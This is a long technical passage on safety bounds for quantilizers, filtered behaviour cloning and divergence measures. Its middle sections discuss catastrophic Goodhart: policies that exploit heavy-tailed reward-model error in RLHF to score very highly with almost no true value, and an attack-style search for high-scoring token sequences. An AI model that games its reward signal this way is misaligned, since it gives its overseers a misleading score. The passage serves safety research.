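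Suppose first that I is at most b. The shortfall b − I is then never negative and averages at most b + k under P, so Taylor's bound applies to it. After filtering, the shortfall averages at most (b + k)/q, so I averages at least −k/q − b(1 − q)/q. The top-fraction filter still has the best guarantee, but at q = 10%, raising the limit b on hidden benefit by one unit lowers that guarantee by nine units.

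The result changes if I has a floor of −b and no ceiling. An adversary can assign the full loss of b to every attempt that passes the filter and make up the average with a large enough benefit on the discarded attempts. The filter therefore guarantees only its average score minus b. Always taking the highest-scoring action risks the same loss but scores higher, so its guarantee is better. Copying the unfiltered demonstrations guarantees their average score minus k. The best strategy is therefore either to always take the highest-scoring action or to copy the unfiltered demonstrations, depending on b and k. Carey's theorem, as printed, is that no strategy can guarantee more than either of these two strategies does. His proof shows only that none can guarantee more than the better of the two, which is enough for his conclusion.

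If the loss has neither a lower nor an upper bound, only unfiltered imitation has any guarantee. Every filter that changes the distribution makes some trajectory more common and another less common, so the adversary can assign an enormous loss to the first and a balancing benefit to the second.

| Hidden reward I | What a top-q filter guarantees | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | E_Q[R] − k/q | Top-fraction filter |
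| Never above b | E_Q[R] − k/q − b(1 − q)/q | Top-fraction filter |
| Never below −b | E_Q[R] − b | Highest-scoring action, or no filter |
| No limits | Nothing | No filter |

MIRI lists a related weakness of quantilizers, which do badly when ordinary actions tend to have either very good or very bad consequences. Suppose half of all human attempts have a hidden value of +100 and the other half −100. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look harmless, but a filter that keeps half of them or fewer could leave only the bad ones.

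Carey also tested filtered cloning on human recordings of three simulated tasks, each with a misleading score. In Video Pinball, the score was game points, and the hidden reward penalised trapping the ball between two bumpers to collect points forever. Only this task had a guarantee, because only its hidden reward had a ceiling, but the filtered policies did somewhat worse than a policy trained on all the recordings. Filtering helped most in Hopper, which had no guarantee. In that task, a one-legged robot should stay upright and move forward, but the score measured how far it leaned at the ankle. Cloning the top 1% did substantially better than cloning everything.

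These results don't contradict the theorems, which only limit losses. The samples were also small, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is about four games. In all three tasks, agents trained by reinforcement learning on the misleading score got high scores but performed poorly on the true goal.

### How precautions disappear

The limit also covers the loss of a good habit if skipping the habit is counted as the harm. Suppose operators glance around for bystanders before moving the arm in 95% of attempts. If the filter keeps only the top tenth of attempts, the share without a glance can rise from 5% to 50%, leaving the habit in only half of the filtered data. In general, if a habit appears in a share a of the demonstrations and the filter keeps a fraction q, the habit's share can fall to 1 − (1 − a)/q, or to zero if that number is negative.

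| Habit in the demonstrations | Lowest share after keeping the top half | Lowest share after keeping the top tenth | Lowest share after best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% | 99.0% |
| 99% | 98% | 90% | 90.4% |
| 95% | 90% | 50% | 59.9% |
| 90% | 80% | 0% | 34.9% |

The best-of-10 figures are a^10 because, in the worst case, an attempt with the precaution is selected only if all ten attempts include it. Best-of-n can't eliminate a habit completely, because sometimes all n attempts include it.

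The worst case is quite plausible for precautions, more so than for accidents. An accident may well slow an attempt down, but looking around takes time, so a score for speed directly rewards operators who don't look. Collisions can therefore rise tenfold even if the score doesn't favour collisions themselves. Suppose a bystander is in the way during 2% of attempts, whether or not the operator looks, and the arm hits the bystander if the operator doesn't look. If operators don't look in 5% of attempts, the original collision rate is 2% of 5%, or 0.1%. If all of those careless attempts are among the fastest tenth, they make up half of the attempts kept, and the collision rate rises to 2% of 50%, or 1%.

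A filter that keeps the top tenth of demonstrations can remove every one that includes all the precautions, even if each precaution is rarely skipped. If there are ten precautions, each missing from 1% of demonstrations, and no demonstration lacks more than one, then 10% of demonstrations lack a precaution. The filter could keep exactly those. Each precaution would still appear in 90% of the filtered data, but no demonstration would include all ten.

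### What the data can certify

The bound is a multiple of the average cost under P, so using it requires knowing that cost. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, which extends Taylor's idea to tasks with many steps, likewise assumes a limit on the cost of the base behaviour. For demonstrations, that limit has to come from inspecting them.

Suppose inspectors examine N independent demonstrations and find no harm. If the true harm rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives p ≈ ln 20/N, or about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. After a top-q filter, the limit becomes

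3/(qN).

For 10,000 demonstrations with no collisions, the limit on the collision rate is 0.03% before filtering, 0.3% after keeping the top tenth and 3% after keeping the top hundredth. To certify a harm rate below one in a million after keeping the top tenth, a developer would need 30 million demonstrations with no harm. For best-of-n, the limit is 3n/N, where N is the total number of attempts.

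In the running example, the inspectors find harm in 10 of the 10,000 attempts, or 0.1%. Keeping the top tenth can raise that rate at most tenfold, to 1%. If the attempts are a sample from a wider population, the 95% upper limit on the population's harm rate is about 0.17%, and the worst case after filtering rises to about 1.7%.

Since qN is also the number of survivors, a developer who inspects only the 1,000 survivors and finds no harm gets the same limit of 3/1,000 for the filtered distribution from the rule of three. Inspecting the 9,000 rejected attempts as well doesn't lower that worst-case limit. It helps only if the developer may change the score later, because a limit on P applies to every filter with the same maximum ratio, not just the one whose survivors were checked.

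The rule assumes that the demonstrations are independent, but recordings often are not. Suppose ten operators made 1,000 attempts each, and collisions come from a careless habit that only some people have. Ten careful operators then count as ten observations, not 10,000. Up to 26% of all operators could have the habit, since 0.74^10 is about 0.05. A top-tenth filter can multiply that share by ten, which puts the limit above 100% and makes it useless.

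The inspectors also have to recognise harm. If they notice only half of harmful attempts, the limit doubles to 6/(qN). If the harm appears later, as when a rough movement weakens a joint that breaks a month later, they may notice none of it.

### Catastrophes and repeated choices

A record without accidents limits how often harm happens, but not how bad it is. An accident with a probability of one in a million has only a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 demonstrations. If it causes a billion units of harm, it adds 1,000 units to the average harm per attempt. No amount of data can certify a limit on average harm unless the harm from a single event is also limited.

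Very different dangers can also have the same average harm. Scratching a plate in every attempt, with 1 unit of harm each time, has the same average as a one-in-a-million accident that does a million units of harm. Filtering can't make the scratches more frequent, because they already happen every time, but it can make the accident ten times as likely. Over 100,000 attempts, the chance of at least one such accident would rise from 9.5% to 63%.

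It therefore makes sense to apply the bound to each kind of harm separately, because the same maximum ratio applies to all of them. Suppose broken plates occur in 1% of demonstrations and the developer will tolerate 5%, while collisions occur in 0.1% and the developer will tolerate 0.2%. The limit on broken plates allows a ratio of 5, but the limit on collisions allows only 2, so the filter has to keep at least half the attempts. For a catastrophe too rare to appear in any record, the developer can't calculate the allowed ratio from the data and needs some other reason to think that people almost never cause it.

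The ratio also grows when the filter acts more than once in an attempt. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a robot stacks plates and then carries them. People stack them too high 1% of the time and turn too sharply 1% of the time, independently, and the plates fall only when both happen, once in 10,000 attempts. A developer who keeps the fastest tenth of the recordings for each stage separately could raise each fault to 10%. The plates would then fall in 1% of attempts, 100 times as often. Keeping the fastest tenth of whole attempts could raise the rate at most tenfold, to 0.1%.

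If each stage causes its own damage and the total is the sum, filtering the stages separately is no worse than filtering whole attempts, because the damage from each stage rises at most tenfold. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* makes a similar assumption, that separate choices cause damage independently, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best policy. The assumption fails for the stacked plates, where neither fault does any damage alone.

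## What a KL figure limits and what it leaves open

Papers on training language models usually report a KL divergence, not a maximum density ratio. If all a developer knows about Q is that KL(Q||P) = K, the amount of harm Q could cause depends on how rare the harm is and how severe it can be.

### Rare events

Let ε be the share of demonstrations that contain some harm, and p the share after filtering. The divergence that counts only harm or no harm can't exceed the full divergence, so

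p·ln(p/ε) + (1 − p)·ln[(1 − p)/(1 − ε)] ≤ K.

Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, turn this into a limit on p. The left side equals p·ln(1/ε) − h(p) plus a small positive term, where h(p) is the entropy of a two-way choice. Since h(p) never exceeds ln 2,

p ≤ (K + ln 2)/ln(1/ε).

With K = ln 10 and ε = 0.1%, the limit is 43.4%. Solving the first inequality numerically gives the exact worst case, 43.2%, which occurs when every harmful attempt becomes 432 times as common and every harmless one becomes 0.57 times as common.

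| Harm rate in the demonstrations | Highest rate at a KL of 2.303 nats | Highest rate at a maximum density ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 64% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 43% | 1% |
| One in a million | 20% | One in 100,000 |
| One in a billion | 13% | One in 100 million |

The KL limit depends on the harm rate only through its logarithm. If people cause an accident once in a million attempts instead of once in a thousand, the density-ratio limit falls by a factor of 1,000, but the KL limit only halves.

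The short formula is loose when K is small because it never drops below ln 2/ln(1/ε), which is 10% in this example. At K = 0.1 nats it gives 11.5%, while the exact limit is 3.7%. Even the exact limit guarantees that a harm rate of 0.1% stays below 1% only if the KL divergence is at most 0.0141 nats, which a top-fraction filter reaches after discarding only 1.4% of the attempts. The maximum density ratio gives the same guarantee when the filter discards up to 90%.

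Gerchinovitz and colleagues also cover quantities that vary between 0 and 1, such as the share of the plates that an attempt breaks. If we draw a number uniformly between 0 and 1 for each attempt and record an event when it falls below that attempt's quantity, the probability of the event equals the average quantity. The draw works the same way under P and Q, so it adds nothing to the divergence. An average breakage of 0.1% can therefore rise to at most 43.2% at a divergence of 2.303 nats.

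### Bounded costs and Pinsker's inequality

Pinsker's inequality is simpler and better known. It limits the total variation, which is the largest change in the probability of any event, to √(K/2). If a loss lies between 0 and B, its average can therefore rise by at most B·√(K/2).

No probability can change by more than 1, so Pinsker's bound of √(K/2) gives no useful limit when K is above 2 nats. This is the case for filters that keep less than 13.5% of attempts, and for best-of-n with n of 20 or more. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound, √(1 − e^(−K)), is always below 1. *On f-Divergences* (2018) finds that Pinsker's bound is tighter up to 1.594 nats and the Bretagnolle–Huber bound is tighter beyond that. At 2.303 nats, the Bretagnolle–Huber bound still allows a rise of 95 percentage points.

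Neither inequality uses the base rate of the harm. At 0.0141 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows the probability of any event to rise by up to 8.4 percentage points. This limit is nearly exact for an event that happens half the time, but a harm with a base rate of 0.1% can rise by at most 0.9 points. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) likewise treats Pinsker's inequality as a relaxation of the two-outcome inequality, and shows that the two-outcome inequality is much tighter for small probabilities.

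Total variation is more useful for a score with limited errors. If the score differs from the true value of every attempt by at most e, selection can raise the average error by at most 2e times the total variation. Mroueh uses this step to turn limits on the score into limits on the true reward. For best-of-10, the average error can rise by at most 1.39e, a tighter limit than Pinsker's inequality would give from the KL divergence.

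### Sub-Gaussian costs

Many costs have no fixed maximum, but very high values may be extremely rare. A cost is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if

ln E_P[exp(λ(c − E_P[c]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2

for every λ. A Gaussian cost with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality.

The limit on a sub-Gaussian cost comes from a general inequality of Donsker and Varadhan. For any positive λ,

λ·E_Q[c] ≤ K + ln E_P[exp(λc)].

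This follows from the earlier proof that exponential weighting gives the highest score for its KL divergence, with the cost in place of the score. Combining it with the definition of a sub-Gaussian cost gives

E_Q[c] − E_P[c] ≤ K/λ + λσ²/2.

The right side is smallest at λ = √(2K)/σ, where it equals √(2σ²K). Mroueh's limit on the gain in score therefore also limits the rise in a hidden harm.

Suppose the peak force on the robot's shoulder joint in each table-clearing attempt is Gaussian, with an average of 50 newtons and a standard deviation of 5. A KL divergence of 2.303 nats allows the average to rise by at most 10.7 newtons. The KL figure therefore gives a useful guarantee about ordinary wear of this kind, even if the developer knows nothing about the filter.

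The formula is easy to misuse because the parameter σ can be much larger than the standard deviation. A harm that occurs in 0.1% of attempts has a standard deviation of 0.032. Using 0.032 as σ would give a limit of 6.9% on the harm rate at 2.303 nats, but the true worst case is 43.2%. The smallest σ that satisfies the definition is 0.269, which gives a limit of 57.8%, correct but weaker than the limit for events.

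A developer also can't confirm from 10,000 attempts that a cost is sub-Gaussian, because the definition restricts even forces that occur once in a million attempts, and the recordings probably contain none of these.

### A large harm at a small divergence

Suppose people cause a certain accident with probability e^(−20), or about once in 485 million attempts, and it costs e^10, or about 22,000 units. Its average cost is e^(−10), or 0.000045 units per attempt. Now let Q raise the probability to e^(−6), about once in 403 attempts, and scale everything else down to make room. The density ratio of the accident is e^14, so the divergence is

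e^(−6) × 14 + (1 − e^(−6)) × ln(1 − e^(−6)) ≈ 0.0347 − 0.0025 = 0.032 nats.

The average cost is now e^4, or about 55 units. This is 1.2 million times its original value, at a divergence of about 0.03 nats. If the logarithm of the maximum density ratio had been 0.032 nats, the average cost could have risen by at most 3.3%.

Because the accident has a fixed cost, the KL figure still limits the average cost, but the limit is far too high to be useful. There is no limit if costs are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a quantity is heavy-tailed under P, some Q has an average as high as you like and a KL divergence from P as small as you like.

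Their proof picks a high threshold t and raises the total probability of all costs above it to b/t. Each of those costs exceeds t, so together they contribute at least b to the average. The divergence is at most about

(b/t) · ln[1/Pr(c > t)].

For a heavy-tailed cost, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so a high enough threshold makes the divergence as small as we like. Because b was arbitrary, the average can also be as high as we like.

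Suppose the probability of a cost above t is 1/t² for t of at least 1, so the average cost is 2. Raising the probability of costs above 10,000 to 1%, while keeping relative probabilities on each side of that threshold the same, raises the average to about 202 with a divergence of 0.128 nats. With a threshold of a million, raising the probability to 0.01% gives the same average with a divergence of only 0.0017 nats.

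Kwa and colleagues also prove the opposite result for light tails. A limit on the KL divergence limits how far the average of a light-tailed quantity can rise, and that rise shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Kwa and colleagues apply their theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on human judgements scores a language model's answers. They write the score as the true value plus an error. A language model can produce any distribution over the complete texts that its base model could have produced, so the Q in the theorem corresponds to an actual policy.

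If the error has heavy tails and the true value has light ones, a policy can have an enormous average score with almost no KL divergence from the base model and no more true value than the base model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Such a policy behaves like the base model almost all of the time, but very rarely produces something with an extremely high score.

"Catastrophic" here means only that optimization brought no benefit. The true value is light-tailed, so a tiny divergence can't lower it much either. Unlimited damage requires a harm that is heavy-tailed under P, as in the calculation with b and t.

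The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ordinary training with a KL penalty would raise both the score and the divergence, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about training that caps the KL divergence at a fixed value. Once the score is very high, making the rare errors more extreme raises it further while adding little KL divergence, and genuine quality becomes what training can give up with the least loss of score.

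*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a plain-language post about the result, originally claimed that observers might find it impossible to tell such a policy from the base model. A commenter objected that extreme trajectories must occur during training for the policy to learn from them, and that rewards large enough to change the policy would stand out as outliers. The post's author accepted this and changed "impossible" to "difficult", but still worried about future training methods whose outliers people can't inspect. The commenter's argument is strong for filtered demonstrations, because every score and weight is on file and a developer can look at the attempts with the largest density ratios.

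The post suggests capping the density ratio of each action, as a quantilizer does, because that still gives positive true value under heavy-tailed error. A developer can also cap the reward, but this doesn't suit every task. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses if the developer clipped its profits.

### Conditioning on a high score

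Kwa and colleagues also study an optimizer that, like a top-fraction filter, accepts only outcomes that score above a threshold. Under heavy-tailed error, raising the threshold eventually fails here too.

Suppose table-clearing times are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, but a faulty timer records an impossibly short time for one attempt in 1,000, regardless of how long the attempt really took.

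| Kept fraction | Share of survivors with a false time | Real saving per attempt, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 17.4 |
| 1% | 10% | 24.3 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 16.8 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

At first a stricter filter finds faster attempts. Then it finds mostly timer faults, and the survivors are no faster than average.

The theorem for heavy-tailed error requires the error to be independent of the true value and subexponential, meaning that when two errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. The true value must also have a sufficiently lighter tail. Under these conditions, the survivors' average true value returns to the average under P as the threshold rises. If the error is still independent but its tail falls faster than any exponential, and the true value has no upper limit, the survivors' average true value grows without limit.

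Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it. They also show that it isn't enough to assume only that the score is unbiased, meaning that the error averages zero at every true value. Let the true value V be a standard Gaussian, and let the error be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. This error is light-tailed and the score is unbiased, yet very high scores come almost entirely from attempts with V between −1 and 1, because only those have any error. Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit of the average true value, but it should be 1. An attempt needs an error of t − V to reach a score of t, and for large t the attempts with V close to 1 are by far the most likely to have one. Their conclusion still holds, since the average true value levels off instead of growing.

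None of this contradicts the quantilizer bound, which holds even for a heavy-tailed hidden cost if its average under P is finite. The filter may still have no benefit.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

The theorems matter in practice only if errors are heavy-tailed, so Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores for random text looked roughly Gaussian, and so did the larger model's scores for the chat model's text. The larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous.

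Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method designed for attacking language models. The best sequence scored only about two points above the base average and was extremely improbable. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. Such a large divergence for so little reward is the opposite of catastrophic Goodhart.

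The evidence is reassuring but limited, because a light-tailed score suggests light-tailed error but doesn't prove it, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a policy to attack a reward model with meaningless tokens, its rewards under a KL penalty had a noticeably heavier upper tail than a Gaussian.

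Light tails also don't guarantee good results. Gao and colleagues found that optimizing hard against a learned reward lowers true quality, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on true quality, so that answers with very high error tend to be bad. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why reinforcement learning from human feedback works as well as it does.

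### Four distributions with the same KL

The choice of rule matters even without heavy tails. The table compares four distributions at a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.303 nats. For the first three, we assume the harmful attempts have the highest scores.

| Distribution | Maximum density ratio | Harm rate, from 0.1% | Harm rate, from one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 10 | 1.0% | 0.001% |
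| Best-of-26 | 26 | 2.6% | 0.0026% |
| Exponential weighting of Gaussian scores | No limit | 17% | 0.46% |
| Worst possible Q | No limit | 43% | 20% |

Best-of-26 has a divergence of 2.297 nats, closer to ln 10 than any other best-of-n. Its harm rate is 1 − 0.999^26, or 2.6%, by the same calculation as for best-of-10.

For Gaussian scores, exponential weighting reaches 2.303 nats when it raises the average by √(2 ln 10) = 2.15 standard deviations. The top 0.1% of the original distribution begins 3.09 standard deviations above the old average. That is 0.94 standard deviations above the new average, so about 17% of the new distribution lies beyond that point.

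Exponential weighting can produce the worst possible Q. Suppose a demonstration scores one point if the person clears the table in under ten seconds and zero otherwise, and only the 0.1% of people who throw the plates manage it. At a temperature of 0.151, a pass gets 761 times the weight of a failure. The divergence is then 2.303 nats, and 43% of the weighted data shows people throwing plates. The 17% figure therefore holds for Gaussian scores, but not for exponential weighting in general.

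For a top-fraction filter, the KL divergence K equals the logarithm of the maximum ratio. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) states that this equality holds only for rules that keep a fixed set of attempts in their original proportions, so every other rule has a maximum ratio larger than e^K.

### Limits from Rényi and chi-squared divergence

When Gaussian scores are weighted exponentially, the density ratio has no maximum. The KL limit is 43%, but the weighting can cause at most 17%. A Rényi divergence of an order between 1 and infinity can give a limit closer to 17%.

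The average cost under Q is the average under P of the density ratio times the cost. By Hölder's inequality, for any α above 1,

E_Q[c] ≤ (E_P[(Q/P)^α])^(1/α) · (E_P[c^(α/(α−1))])^((α−1)/α).

The first factor equals exp[(α − 1)·D_α(Q||P)/α], by the definition of the Rényi divergence. If the cost is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, the second factor is a power of the base rate ε, and

p ≤ (ε · e^(D_α))^((α−1)/α).

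At infinite order, this formula gives the familiar limit of ε times the maximum density ratio. As α approaches 1, the exponent approaches zero and the limit approaches 100%, so the formula does not recover the KL limit. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) points out that lowering α reduces the divergence but also lowers the exponent, which loosens the limit. The best order is often an intermediate one.

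Order 2 has a simpler form. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the variance of the density ratio under P, and D_2 = ln(1 + χ²). The rise in average cost is the covariance between the density ratio and the cost, so it can't exceed the product of their standard deviations:

E_Q[c] − E_P[c] ≤ √(χ² · Var_P(c)).

The χ² bound uses the ordinary variance, unlike the sub-Gaussian formula. In the accident example, the cost has a variance of about 1 and χ² is about 2,980, so the cost can rise by at most about 55 units, which matches the actual rise. A developer who had checked χ² instead of KL would have seen the problem.

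For exponential weighting of Gaussian scores, the Rényi divergence of order α is α·K. With L = ln(1/ε), the best order is √(L/K), and the limit becomes

p ≤ exp[−(√L − √K)²],

as long as K is below L.

| Harm rate before weighting | Worst harm after weighting | KL limit | Order-2 limit | Limit at the best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17% | 43% | 32% | 29% (order 1.73) |
| One in a million | 0.46% | 20% | 1.0% | 0.79% (order 2.45) |

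The improvement is modest for the more common harm but large for the rarer one. It also depends on how strong the weighting is. With a base rate of 0.1%, the KL limit is the lower of the two only above about 4 nats.

The scores must also have thin tails. If they follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 instead of a Gaussian, a temperature of 1.257 gives the same 2.303 nats, but χ² is infinite because the average squared weight is finite only at temperatures above 2. Lower orders give a finite limit, but the best of them is 70%, well above the KL limit of 43%. The worst harm this weighting can cause is 24%. A developer can always compute both limits and use the lower one.

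To limit the average loss through Hölder's inequality, order 2 requires the squared loss to have a finite average, while order 3 requires this only of the loss to the power 1.5. For the loss whose probability of exceeding t is 1/t², order 3 therefore gives a limit but order 2 does not. The maximum density ratio requires only that the loss itself have a finite average.

Zhang and colleagues prove a result of this kind for sub-Weibull costs, whose probability of exceeding t falls at least as fast as exp(−(t/s)^θ), up to a constant factor. Here s is the scale, and the tail can be heavy when θ is below 1. For these costs, a bound on the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 also bounds the rise in cost. The bound on the rise grows like (Rényi divergence + constant)^(1/θ). The Rényi divergence of best-of-n never exceeds ln n, so its rise in cost is bounded too.

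For a given Rényi divergence of order α, the rule with the highest expected score discards every demonstration whose score R is below a threshold r and gives the rest a weight of (R − r)^(1/(α−1)). At order 2, the weight rises linearly above the threshold, as it does in chi-squared training methods. At very high orders, the weights above the threshold become nearly equal, and the rule turns into a top-fraction filter. As the order approaches 1, it turns into exponential weighting.

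### What KL does well

One practical advantage of KL divergence over the other measures is the earlier rule that the divergence of a whole attempt is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, even if each action depends on the ones before it. Rényi divergences also add when steps are independent. *Shifted Composition III* (2024) explains that for dependent steps, a supremum replaces the expectation in the KL rule, so the sum has to use the worst situation that could arise at each step.

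Suppose one attempt in 1,000 reaches a situation where the new policy's choices diverge from human ones by 4.6 nats. This adds only 0.0046 nats to the KL divergence of the whole attempt, while the worst-case rule counts at least the full 4.6. The KL rule describes typical behaviour more realistically, but because it averages over attempts, it gives little weight to the rare situations where an accident might happen.

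A small change in actions can also have large consequences. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* described a proposal to penalise changes in the situations a policy reaches, instead of changes in its actions. The commenter's example was a car on a cliff road, where a slightly higher chance of a sharp turn can be disastrous. The reply was that the two ideas complement each other, because a KL penalty on situations would still fail under heavy tails.

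KL is also easy to estimate. A developer draws attempts from the new policy and averages their log density ratios. For exponential weighting of Gaussian scores at 2.303 nats, about 460 attempts give a standard error of 0.1 nats. Estimating the order-2 divergence to the same standard error takes about 9,900, because a few huge ratios dominate the average. A developer can't establish the maximum ratio from any sample, because the attempt with the largest ratio may not have been drawn. For a top-fraction filter or best-of-n, the developer knows the maximum from the rule itself.

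A KL penalty often helps in practice, regardless of what could happen in the worst case. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on an ordinary reward model performed much better with a KL penalty than without one. But with a reward model designed to give low estimates for unfamiliar answers, the policy did better without the penalty.

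## How a cloned policy can depart further than its filtered data

The figures so far assume that the cloned policy produces trajectories with exactly the distribution Q. But training only approximates the filtered data, and in use the policy meets a different mix of situations from the one in that data. Both of these differences can take the policy further from human behaviour than the kept fraction implies.

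### Easy and hard episodes

The following example uses invented numbers, not experimental results. In 90% of table-clearing episodes, nothing goes wrong and everyone succeeds. In the other 10%, a plate is stuck to the table and the only way to clear it is to wrench it loose, which 1% of people do. The filter keeps every attempt that clears the table, which is 0.9 + 0.001 = 90.1% of attempts. The filtered data therefore diverge from the original by ln(1/0.901) = 0.104 nats, and no trajectory becomes more than 1.11 times as common.

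In the filtered data, people wrench every stuck plate, so a policy that copies the data perfectly will wrench every stuck plate it encounters. The filter removed most examples of stuck plates from the data, but 10% of real tables still have one.

| | Human demonstrations | Filtered data | Cloned policy in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a stuck plate | 10% | 0.11% | 10% |
| Episodes with wrenching | 0.1% | 0.11% | 10% |
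| KL from human behaviour, in nats | 0 | 0.104 | 0.461 |
| Maximum density ratio | 1 | 1.11 | 100 |

If wrenching always hits a bystander, the harm rate rises from 0.1% to 10%. A developer who applied the quantilizer bound to the kept fraction would expect at most 0.111%. The bound holds for the filtered data but not for the clone, because the clone's distribution is different.

### The rule for pass rates

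Let x now stand for the situation at the start of an episode, P(x) for its natural frequency, and p(x) for the share of human attempts from x that pass the filter. Assume for now that the outcome depends only on the situation and the person's choices. The kept fraction q is the average of p(x), weighted by P(x).

Among attempts that start from x, the survivors become 1/p(x) times as common. The clone meets each situation at its natural frequency and copies the survivors, so every trajectory it produces has a density ratio of 1/p(x). Therefore

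KL(clone||P) = Σ P(x) · ln[1/p(x)],

and the maximum density ratio is 1/min p(x). For the stuck plates, the sum is 0.9 × ln 1 + 0.1 × ln 100 = 0.461 nats.

The clone's divergence is never below ln(1/q), where q is the average pass rate. The divergence is the average of ln(1/p), where p is the pass rate in each situation, and because ln(1/p) is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that this average is at least ln(1/q). The two are equal only if the pass rate is the same in every situation. The clone's divergence exceeds ln(1/q) by the KL divergence of the natural mix of situations from the filtered mix, which is 0.356 nats here.

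A top-fraction filter has the same problem, since an attempt passes if it beats the cutoff. Suppose a developer keeps the fastest tenth of all attempts. Half the tables are easy, and 19.8% of attempts at those beat the cutoff, compared with 0.2% at the hard tables. The filtered data have a divergence of 2.303 nats and a maximum ratio of 10, while the clone has a divergence of 3.92 nats and a maximum ratio of 500. A harm that occurs in 0.1% of human attempts at hard tables could therefore occur in half of the clone's attempts at them.

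Keeping the fastest tenth at each table avoids this, as best-of-n does, because every table then has the same pass rate. If nobody passes in some situation, the filtered data contain no example of it, so the formula doesn't apply and the clone has to extrapolate from other situations.

Choosing within each table doesn't help with chance events partway through an attempt. Suppose an attempt has ten stages, each with an independent 10% chance of a stuck plate. A filter that keeps only fully successful attempts retains 0.901^10, or 35%, of them, so the filtered data diverges from human behaviour by 1.04 nats. The clone diverges by ten times 0.461, or 4.61 nats. It wrenches a plate about once per attempt, compared with about once in 100 attempts for people.

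Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives the general formula for cloning the attempts that pass. The clone takes an action with the human probability multiplied by

(chance of passing after the action) / (chance of passing before the choice).

Both chances assume that a person carries on from there. He also shows that the filter multiplies each situation's frequency by its pass rate divided by q. Stuck plates therefore become 90 times rarer in the data, and wrenching a stuck plate becomes 100 times more likely.

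### Luck after the choice

Random outcomes after an action have the opposite effect on the divergence. Suppose 10% of people throw the plates into the bin. Half of the throws land and save a lot of time, and the other half break a plate. Everyone else carries the plates, and 1 in 18 of their attempts is fast enough to pass, purely by luck. The filter keeps 10% of all attempts, half of which are throws, and the filtered data have a divergence of 2.303 nats.

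The clone learns to throw half the time, but half of its throws miss. Its divergence is 0.5 × ln 5 + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.511 nats, much less than that of the filtered data. However, the clone breaks a plate in 25% of attempts, compared with 5% for people and none in the filtered data, where every throw landed.

An inspector who found no damage in 1,000 surviving attempts could put a valid limit of 0.3% on the damage rate in the filtered data, but that limit would not apply to the clone. The clone's rate is still at most 1/q times the human rate, as long as all the chance events come after the choice. In this example, the clone's breakage rate is five times the human rate, within the limit of ten times.

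Russo gives an extreme case with two levers that people pull equally often. One succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%. Keeping only the successes moves the data one bit from human behaviour, but the cloned policy moves only 0.00005 nats, and its success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%.

Russo proves that exact cloning of successful attempts never lowers the success rate. In every situation, the relative gain in success rate from changing the next choice equals the chi-squared divergence of the clone's choices from the human ones. Both equal the variance of the success rate across human choices, divided by the square of its mean. For a stuck plate all three are 99, since the success rate goes from 1% to 100%. Russo's conclusion that the method is conservative and cannot cause dangerous shifts is right for the success rate he analyses. But the proof doesn't limit harm that the success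 rate doesn't measure, and a clone that wrenches every stuck plate is consistent with his theorem.

### Asking a policy for a good outcome

Decision Transformer and similar methods train on every attempt and then condition the policy on a high outcome. If the policy learns perfectly, conditioning on success gives the same actions as cloning the successes, so it errs in the same way when success depends partly on luck.

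*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates this with a choice between a sure reward of 1 and two gambles, where people pick each option a third of the time. One gamble pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. Of the attempts that earned exactly 1, two thirds took the sure reward and one third took this gamble. A policy that copies those attempts averages −0.17, no matter how much data it has.

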